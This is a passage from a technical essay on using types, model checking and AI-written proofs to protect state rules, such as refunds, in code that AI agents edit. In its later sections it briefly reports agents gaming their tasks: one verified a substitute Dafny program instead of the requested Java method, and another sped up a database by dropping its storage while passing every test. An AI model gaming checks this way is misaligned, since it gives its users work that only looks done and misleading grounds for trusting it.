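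Most of Android's older code is in C and C++, whose compilers do not enforce these rules. Vander Stoep and Rebert of Google reported in 2024 that memory-safety faults had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent, after the team began writing most new code in memory-safe languages. Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* put the share below 20 percent in 2025.

The Android team had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. About 4 percent of the Rust code was inside `unsafe` blocks.

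The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because people have had many more years to find faults in the C and C++ code, and the Rust code may do different jobs. But a gap of more than a thousand times is too large for these differences alone to explain. New code usually has more vulnerabilities than old code, which should have put Rust at a disadvantage. Vander Stoep and Rebert use the same fact to explain why the total fell so quickly while most of the old code stayed in place. Five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, so it makes sense to change the language of new code first.

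Android's result only partly carries over to payments. The rules for memory are the same in every program, so Rust's designers could build them into the language, and programmers benefit without writing a specification. Refund rules differ from shop to shop, and Rust enforces them only if somebody has given the payment states separate types. Android's figures don't measure how often programmers do that. Vander Stoep reports that Android's teams reverted medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. This may mean that the Rust changes had fewer mistakes of other kinds too, but the type of work and the people doing it could also explain the difference.

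#### Bugs in the checker

A type system also depends on the compiler that implements it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) describes tests of four ways to find bugs with language models. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that the team asked Claude to prove that safe Rust code is type-safe, and Claude returned dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program with no `unsafe` code that reads memory after freeing it, because of a fault that had been in the compiler for more than seven years. Claude also found over a hundred flaws in the part of Linux that checks small programs, called eBPF programs, before the kernel runs them.

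Such flaws barely affect Android's numbers because programmers seldom write the strange code that triggers them. An agent repairing a refund button is unlikely to write it either. The flaws become important if the author of the code is trying to get past the check.

### Proofs that 123 libraries don't crash

Until 2026, teams that wanted to formally verify software usually had to write it with the proof in mind. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, instead started from existing open-source libraries and had Claude write the proofs.

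The statements Claude proved came from fuzz tests, each of which feeds random input to one entry point of a library and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously on open-source projects. Claude proved, for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, that no input could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a line in the program that stops it if a stated condition is false. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs assume that the input is smaller than 64 MB and that the program runs as a single thread on a modelled RISC-V processor, with a fixed memory budget and a model of how Linux behaves.

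The work took a few weeks. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the proofs total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point. Rocq's kernel, a small program that verifies each proof step, checked them in place of human readers. The proofs are about the compiled program, so a compiler error would make a proof fail. The results still rely on trusting Rocq's kernel, the models of the processor and of Linux, and the translation of each fuzz test into a mathematical statement.

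Claude found and patched bugs that Anthropic says had escaped detection for years, so for those libraries the proof covers the patched code. The team also published specifications for targets that it could not prove, so the 239 include only the successes.

Very little of this result concerns the state transitions a business cares about. The widened refund function doesn't crash, so it would pass. In the later study, Anthropic defines logic bugs as behavior that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and reports that they rarely cause a failure that an automated tool can detect.

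The exception is assertions, because a failed assertion counts as a crash. The shop could write an entry point that treats its input as a list of payment actions and asserts the refund rule after each one:

```
test(input):
    p = new_payment(100)
    for each byte b in input:
        attempt action number (b mod 4) on p
        assert p.refunded <= p.captured
```

A refused action leaves the payment unchanged. A fuzzer would try some of these lists of actions, while a proof like Claude's would cover every list that fits in 64 MB, up to about 64 million actions. After the agent's change, the two-byte list "authorize, refund" fails the assertion, so no proof exists. A method designed to rule out crashes thus enforces a rule about states, and the shop's engineers had to supply only the one line stating that rule.

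Such a proof would still miss the race between two servers, and any money that the code sends without recording it.

### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind's 2026 proofs about Signal, the encrypted messaging app, cover a much richer property. Signal's protocol is a state machine. It begins with a handshake called PQXDH, in which two phones agree on a first secret key. Then a mechanism called the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys as the phones exchange messages. Each phone has to move its keys forward at the right moments and delete the old ones, because skipping a step or reusing a key could expose messages.

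In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved several properties that depend on these steps, including forward secrecy (somebody who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages) and post-compromise security (the conversation becomes private again some time after a theft). They also proved authentication and the secrecy of the handshake.

In their system, an agent guided by people writes the specification in Lean, other agents write proofs on their own, and Lean's kernel accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved specification. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, although Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) give only "over three million" in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, so such counts are a rough guide at best. The proofs depend on about 26,000 unproved lines, which contain the specification and a description of the AArch64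 instructions that most phones use.

There are about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proofs are one of the best uses of language models, because a checker rejects any invalid proof. The 26,000 trusted lines have no such checker and are three times as long as seL4's C code, so reviewing them is a substantial job.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proof covers a small command-line program linked with Signal's library. It sets up two-person conversations and exchanges messages. Most of the proofs assume an attacker with an ordinary computer and rely on standard assumptions about the underlying cryptography. A separate proof shows that the handshake stays secret from a future quantum computer, in a simpler model that treats encryption as unbreakable without the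 key. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the proofs leave out group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, and leaks through side channels such as timing.

Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a news report that the four-week project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. That makes it hard to tell whether the proof could have failed at all. To find out, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into test versions of the program, much like adding an early refund to the payment model to see whether it violates the invariant. In both cases the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated one of the security theorems. The sample is small and the team knew about both bugs in advance, but bugs that occurred in real code are better evidence than artificial changes.

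### Bugs outside the verified part

Signal's newer, post-quantum ratchet uses cryptographic code from libcrux, a library that comes with proofs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in code that had no proof. One of the 13 made Signal fail to decrypt real messages, because two versions of the same routine, written for different processors, ordered the bytes in a number differently. Others included a missing check on keys from the other party and a counter that could overflow, making the program reuse a number that must never repeat.

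The last of these is effectively an invalid transition, because the code reused a number that it was allowed to use only once.

Kobeissi's main complaint is about communication, because users who heard that the libraries were verified assumed this meant all of the code. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, Kobeissi found the same kinds of gap in Amazon's verified cryptography, but Amazon says openly that its proofs cover only parts of its libraries. Amazon also keeps a machine-readable record of what it has verified, which is a useful practice for a team with coding agents. With such a list in the shop's build, the merge check can treat changes to verified code differently from changes to the unverified code around it, and can detect when an agent moves a function from one group to the other.

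Amazon also rechecks its proofs on every code change, and so does Signal for the core of its new ratchet. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs that run in Signal's build and report an error when a change breaks an expected invariant and might crash the program. Signal's engineers maintain and extend these proofs as part of their normal work. Of all these projects, Signal's comes closest to a guardrail on a coding agent, because it checks each new change and not only a finished version. However, most of the rules it enforces concern crashes, and it covers only a small part of the code.

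### How far the results carry over to an ordinary codebase

Outsiders seldom found bugs in the parts of these projects that proofs covered. The strongest support comes from Csmith, which tested the verified and unverified parts of CompCert alike, and from Fonseca and colleagues, who looked for protocol bugs and found none. The bugs were mainly where verified code met the rest of the system, but also in specifications and tools.

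However, the teams chose targets that suit verification. The C language, the Raft protocol and Signal's handshake have precise written definitions that change slowly. A payment workflow is much smaller, but its rules come from business decisions and the payment provider's terms, which can change. If the shop switches to a provider that allows voids after capture, the old proof still passes even though the rule it verifies is now wrong.

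The older projects also had rare expertise. seL4's designers kept the kernel simple because they knew they would have to prove the code. The 2026 projects weaken this objection, because they began with code that other people had written without planning to prove it. But specialists in formal verification or cryptography set them up, and AI companies ran them with their own models. Ordinary teams may already get much of the benefit without finishing a proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads development of Anthropic's coding agent, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's code libraries. A couple of short prompts led to 16 changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus stress that this shows formalizing code is a good way to find bugs, not that the resulting code is correct. Specula's 249 bugs support the same conclusion.

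Published cases also tend to be successes, since a team that gives up on a proof usually has little reason to write about it. MongoDB's account of its abandoned attempt at trace validation is a rare exception. Managers therefore can't use the published record to estimate how likely a new project is to succeed.

None of these projects measured what happens when coding agents edit verified code for months. The proofs in Signal's build may eventually provide such evidence. Until then, the most practical lesson for the shop is where past bugs occurred. If it protects its payment states with types or a proof, it should expect the remaining faults in the function that loads a payment from the database, in the messages to the payment service, and in the rules nobody wrote down. The first two take little effort to test. The shop can feed the loading function rows that no correct program would write,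 repeat a refund request, and cut the connection just after a capture.

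## Cost, usability and adoption

The verified projects had expert teams and rules that rarely changed. An ordinary team has to decide whether its software has enough state rules to justify these checks, and whether its programmers and agents can work with them.

### How common state rules are

An object protocol is the set of rules for using an object that changes state. In 2011 Nels Beckman, Duri Kim and Jonathan Aldrich counted such protocols in 1.9 million lines of open-source Java. As Aldrich explains in *Corpus Studies & Formative Studies for PL Design*, they counted a type if its objects move between a finite number of states at run time and callers must know the state to use the object correctly. They used a tool to find code that tests a field and then throws an exception, as the shop's refund function does, and checked the candidates by hand.

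At least 7.2 percent of the types defined a protocol, and at least 13.3 percent of classes used one. Only 2.5 percent of types defined type parameters, which specify, for example, what kind of element a list holds. Seven categories covered 98 percent of the protocols, including rules that allow a method to run only once, like the shop's refund.

The true share is higher, because the tool missed protocols that the code does not enforce with an exception. The count covers objects in memory, not status columns in business databases, so a company can't use it to estimate how many workflows like the payment workflow it has. Named states are routine in network software. *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (2022) reviewed 50 widely used implementations of network protocols and lists their state variables, which take their values from a fixed list of named constants. Developers invented many of these states,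 so the protocols' official documents do not mention them.

Programmers do get these rules wrong. Jaspan and Aldrich (2011), in *Are Object Protocols Burdensome?*, read 427 threads on the help forums of two web frameworks and found 69 about a broken protocol. In 45 percent of those, the program misbehaved without throwing an exception. Answers took 62 hours on average, but the median was 11 hours on one forum and 22 on the other. Breaking the same rule in different ways produced different symptoms, so developers could not find earlier answers by searching. The study excluded unsolved questions, and its data can't be used to calculate an error rate because people usually post only when stuck.

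### Trials with programmers

In one study, six professional programmers working on tasks with object protocols spent 71 percent of their time on four questions: what state an object is in, what it can do there, which states permit an operation, and how to get from one state to another. A later study by Sunshine, Herbsleb and Aldrich, *Structuring Documentation to Support State Search*, tested whether better documentation would help. Twenty students answered questions about Java libraries, half using the standard documentation and half using a version that grouped each class's methods by state. The second group answered the state questions in 46 percent of the time the first group took and was 7.6 times less likely to get one wrong.

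Aldrich suggests that typestate may therefore be more useful as documentation that the compiler keeps accurate than as a guarantee. A coding agent has to answer the same four questions before it edits the payment code, so it might benefit too, but we can't tell how much from the students' results.

Coblenz and Aldrich tested typestate and ownership by randomly assigning 20 programmers from a university, most with some professional experience, to Obsidian or Solidity. After about 90 minutes of training, the participants were given three tasks, in which they could compile their programs but not run them.

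| Task | Correct in Solidity | Correct in Obsidian | Typical errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return the money of an outbid bidder | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Seven Solidity programs lost money, and no finished Obsidian program did |
| Stop a patient from using one prescription at several pharmacies | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Seven Solidity participants did not finish |
| Design a casino's betting contract | 1 of 8 finished programs | 0 of 4 finished programs | Four Solidity programs lost or invented tokens, and all four Obsidian programs discarded or created them improperly |

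In the auction task, four participants using Solidity overwrote the refund owed to a bidder instead of adding to it. Two participants using Obsidian got a compiler error because their code lost money, and both fixed it. One Obsidian participant sent the money to the wrong bidder, which Obsidian's types allow.

In the prescription task, six participants using Obsidian changed one function's signature so that the pharmacy takes ownership of the prescription. In a trial of an older version of the language, four of six people had solved a similar task, all with considerable help. *PLIERS* (2019) describes how Obsidian's designers revised the language in response to such trials, sometimes after every participant.

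The casino task went badly in both languages. Obsidian participants took 64 minutes on average, compared with 37 for Solidity. All four who finished misused `disown`, which discards an asset, although the tutorial had warned them about it. One left a comment saying that the code "just throws the bettor's money away and hopes they find it eventually." None of them used typestate in the interfaces they designed, and they tested the game's state at run time instead.

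The samples are small, and only the fastest Obsidian participants reached the casino. The ban on running code probably favored Obsidian, while the Solidity group had more programming experience. Still, participants used ownership well in code somebody else had designed, but poorly when they had to do the design themselves. For the shop, this suggests a person should settle the types for the payment states before agents write code that uses them.

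Coblenz and Aldrich note that programmers find ownership one of the harder parts of learning Rust. Rust restricts every change to an object, while Obsidian restricts only changes of state. Many participants learned Obsidian's version in 90 minutes, which suggests that Rust's additional restrictions cause much of the difficulty. Engineers at Amazon, from beginners to the most senior, learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, according to the 2015 account of formal methods there. They were probably more eager to learn it than most engineers.

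### What holds teams back

In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne says the usual answer, that formal methods cost too much, is partly true but explains little. Wayne distinguishes writing a precise specification from proving that something meets it. Typestate and model checking need far less proof than a project like seL4, but they have other drawbacks.

Typestate adds code, although the Obsidian programs were not consistently longer than the Solidity ones. Changing the code later may be a larger burden. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) warns that very strong types widen the scope of a change, because a change to one type spreads to every type that depends on it. If the shop changes its refund rules often, it has to do this extra work each time.

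Misleading error messages can make a mistake harder to fix. One Obsidian participant called an operation that did not exist, and the compiler reported an error about the ownership of its argument. The participant did not finish the task. An AI agent that receives such a message may change the wrong line.

Many languages also have no direct support for checking object protocols. *On using VeriFast, VerCors, Plural, and KeY to check object usage* (Mota, Giunti and Ravara, 2022) reports that Java programmers usually have to avoid sharing objects that have a protocol or use a tool that requires proofs. Existing code often shares such objects, and types can't protect a database row from changes made by other services.

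How much time a check adds to a build depends on the check. Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, has a model in Lean and a production version in Rust. De Moura reports in *Lean* that about 100 million random tests compare the two each night, and that each test takes 5 microseconds in Lean and 7 in Rust. That adds up to about 20 minutes of processor time, which is fine overnight but slow after every edit.

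The last barrier is that too few people can review the result. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like seL4's. More people can read a specification, but reading one still takes expertise. The payment table is an exception, because someone in the shop's finance department can check all 20 entries.

### What a proof used to cost and costs now

seL4's proof took 20 person-years. Kleppmann calculates that this is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of C. At that rate, proving a 300-line payment module would take 150 working days. For most software, Kleppmann argues, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than that. The developer's incentive is weaker still, because users bear much of the cost of bugs.

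ImperialViolet gives a recent comparison. The blog describes a program in Lean that decompresses files in the Zstandard format. Part of the format is a state machine whose states each stand for a symbol. To find the next state, the program reads a certain number of bits and adds them to a base number stored with the current one. Several language models proved, among other things, that:

- every such step leads to a valid state
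- for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there

The proofs took about 20 minutes and a fraction of the monthly quota of a $20 subscription. The models had to rewrite some of the code into a form that was easier to reason about, and the finished decompressor was ten times slower than the standard tool.

Modeling whole systems has also become faster. Microsoft's engineers needed about two months to match a TLA+ model to their code, while Specula's agents do similar work in hours.

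### Kleppmann's prediction and the reply

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream in software engineering. Language models would make proofs far cheaper, and AI-written code would increase the need for them because a proof could replace human review. Kleppmann expected culture to be the last obstacle, because engineers would be slow to notice that the methods had become practical.

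The fall in cost has largely happened, as ImperialViolet's figures and Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries show. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes tools that translate production cryptography code from Rust into Lean, where AI systems help complete the proofs, so a team doesn't have to rewrite its code in a special language first. Signal has joined a public project to verify its protocol and Rust code, according to Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean. De Moura counted more than 200,000 installations of Lean's programming environment and 8,000 code repositories containing Lean in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), but de Moura created the language, and many of its users are mathematicians.

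Mainstream use is further off. Most published projects concern cryptography, compression and other code with a stable written standard. Lorica (2026) judges in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* that most engineering teams are not ready to verify whole applications, and suggests they start by using verification tools to find bugs.

A common reply to the prediction is that the difficulty moves to the specification. *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (Congdon, 2025) discussed this within days. A seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science center, called writing and maintaining specifications an essential future skill for software engineers. Kleppmann had already raised the problem but thought it manageable, because a specification takes much less time to write than a proof. As a shortcut, De Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and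 having the AI prove that a fast one behaves identically. The payment table could serve as the slow program if its 20 entries are right.

Agents therefore remove some barriers by writing the additional types, moving old code to new languages and finding proofs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Willison linked to Jarred Sumner's account of using agents to port about 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. But a port like this does not by itself add types for the business states. Agents also don't know which refunds the business intends to allow, and they can write specifications that leave out the rule that matters.

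Agents can also set up the tools. Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz, in *FM Meets AI*, wrote instructions that let an agent choose from more than 60 verifiers and run one without manual installation. Without them, an agent asked to check a Java method wrote a separate Dafny program and verified that instead, until the user stepped in. In another example, looking up one tool's version and maintainers cost $0.18 without the instructions and $0.093 with them.

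These costs are small, but waiting can matter more. If 30 changes a day each need a new proof that takes 20 minutes to find, the searches take 10 hours in total. Agents can search in parallel. A change that leaves the old proof valid needs only a recheck, so the delay depends on how often changes break proofs.

### lean-zip: letting agents change more

Supporters of verification also argue that it lets agents change code more freely. Their main example is lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean. According to de Moura, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude, with minimal human guidance, write the library, pass zlib's existing tests and prove this property:

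decompress(compress(data)) = data

The proof covers every compression level for data smaller than 1 GiB, a limit Claude added to make it easier. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, the work took about a week and 32,000 lines of proof.

Agents then repeatedly rewrote the code to make it faster. If a change broke the proof, the project could not accept the change until the proof worked again, so nobody had to inspect each version in detail. Lorica reports a benchmark in which lean-zip compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds and a Rust library took 5.77 seconds. Other libraries were faster than both, and lean-zip used more memory. zkSecurity's *zk.golf* describes a similar process for SHA-256, a standard way to compute a file's fingerprint. People wrote the specification, and agents produced a proven implementation, then optimized it.

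Code can satisfy a specification and still fail at anything the specification leaves out. Two functions that copy the data unchanged also satisfy lean-zip's equation, so the project needs tests and benchmarks to check that files get smaller. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, while still passing every test.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip with 105 million random inputs. It found no memory errors in the library's Lean code. It did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had no proof, and a memory error in Lean's own runtime system, which every Lean program relies on.

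### The move to typed languages

Teams have adopted ordinary type checking much faster than proofs. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* reports that TypeScript became the most used language on the site in August 2025, with about 2.6 million contributors, 66 percent more than a year earlier. The article attributes part of the growth to web frameworks that now use TypeScript by default, and describes the evidence for AI's influence as correlational. GitHub sells an AI coding assistant, which the article invites readers to try.

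Mündler and colleagues found that 94 percent of compile errors were type errors, and the article includes a joke about a world where that share of failures disappears. But preventing type errors made few additional programs work. A TypeScript project can store a payment's status as plain text, so these figures don't show how many teams use types for their state rules. Teams using TypeScript do, however, already have a compiler that can check those rules.

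### An order of adoption

A team can add the checks in order of the effort they take, starting with the least. No study has compared orders, so the order below is a judgment based on the cases above.

| Step | What the team adds | Continuing cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Closed state types | A sum type with a fixed list of states, and a rule against catch-all branches | Very little |
| 2. Typestate in critical modules | One type per state, in a file that only a person can approve | Wider changes when the business rules change |
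| 3. A model of the protocol | A short TLA+ or Quint model with a few invariants | Someone who can read the invariants |
| 4. Conformance checks | Tests or logs that compare the code with the model | Upkeep of the log statements and glue code |

The first step suits almost any project in TypeScript, Java or Rust, because the compiler lists the places that need changes and an agent can make them. The shop should add the 20 tests and the database constraints at the same time, since they take just as little work and catch errors that the types miss.

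Typestate is worth its cost where a forbidden action loses money or can't be undone. The refund qualifies, but a shopping cart probably doesn't.

A state-machine model becomes useful when several servers or companies can act on the same record. If one conditional database update prevents every harmful race condition, the team can skip the model. Otherwise, an AI agent can draft the model in an afternoon, and the people who know the business should write its invariants.

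Conformance checks come last because they need the most upkeep, but a team whose agents often edit the modeled code should not put them off for long. Amazon releases a version of Cedar only when the model, proofs and comparison tests are up to date. A small workflow can adopt a similar rule much earlier, because the 84 payment sequences need no logging and run in the ordinary merge check.
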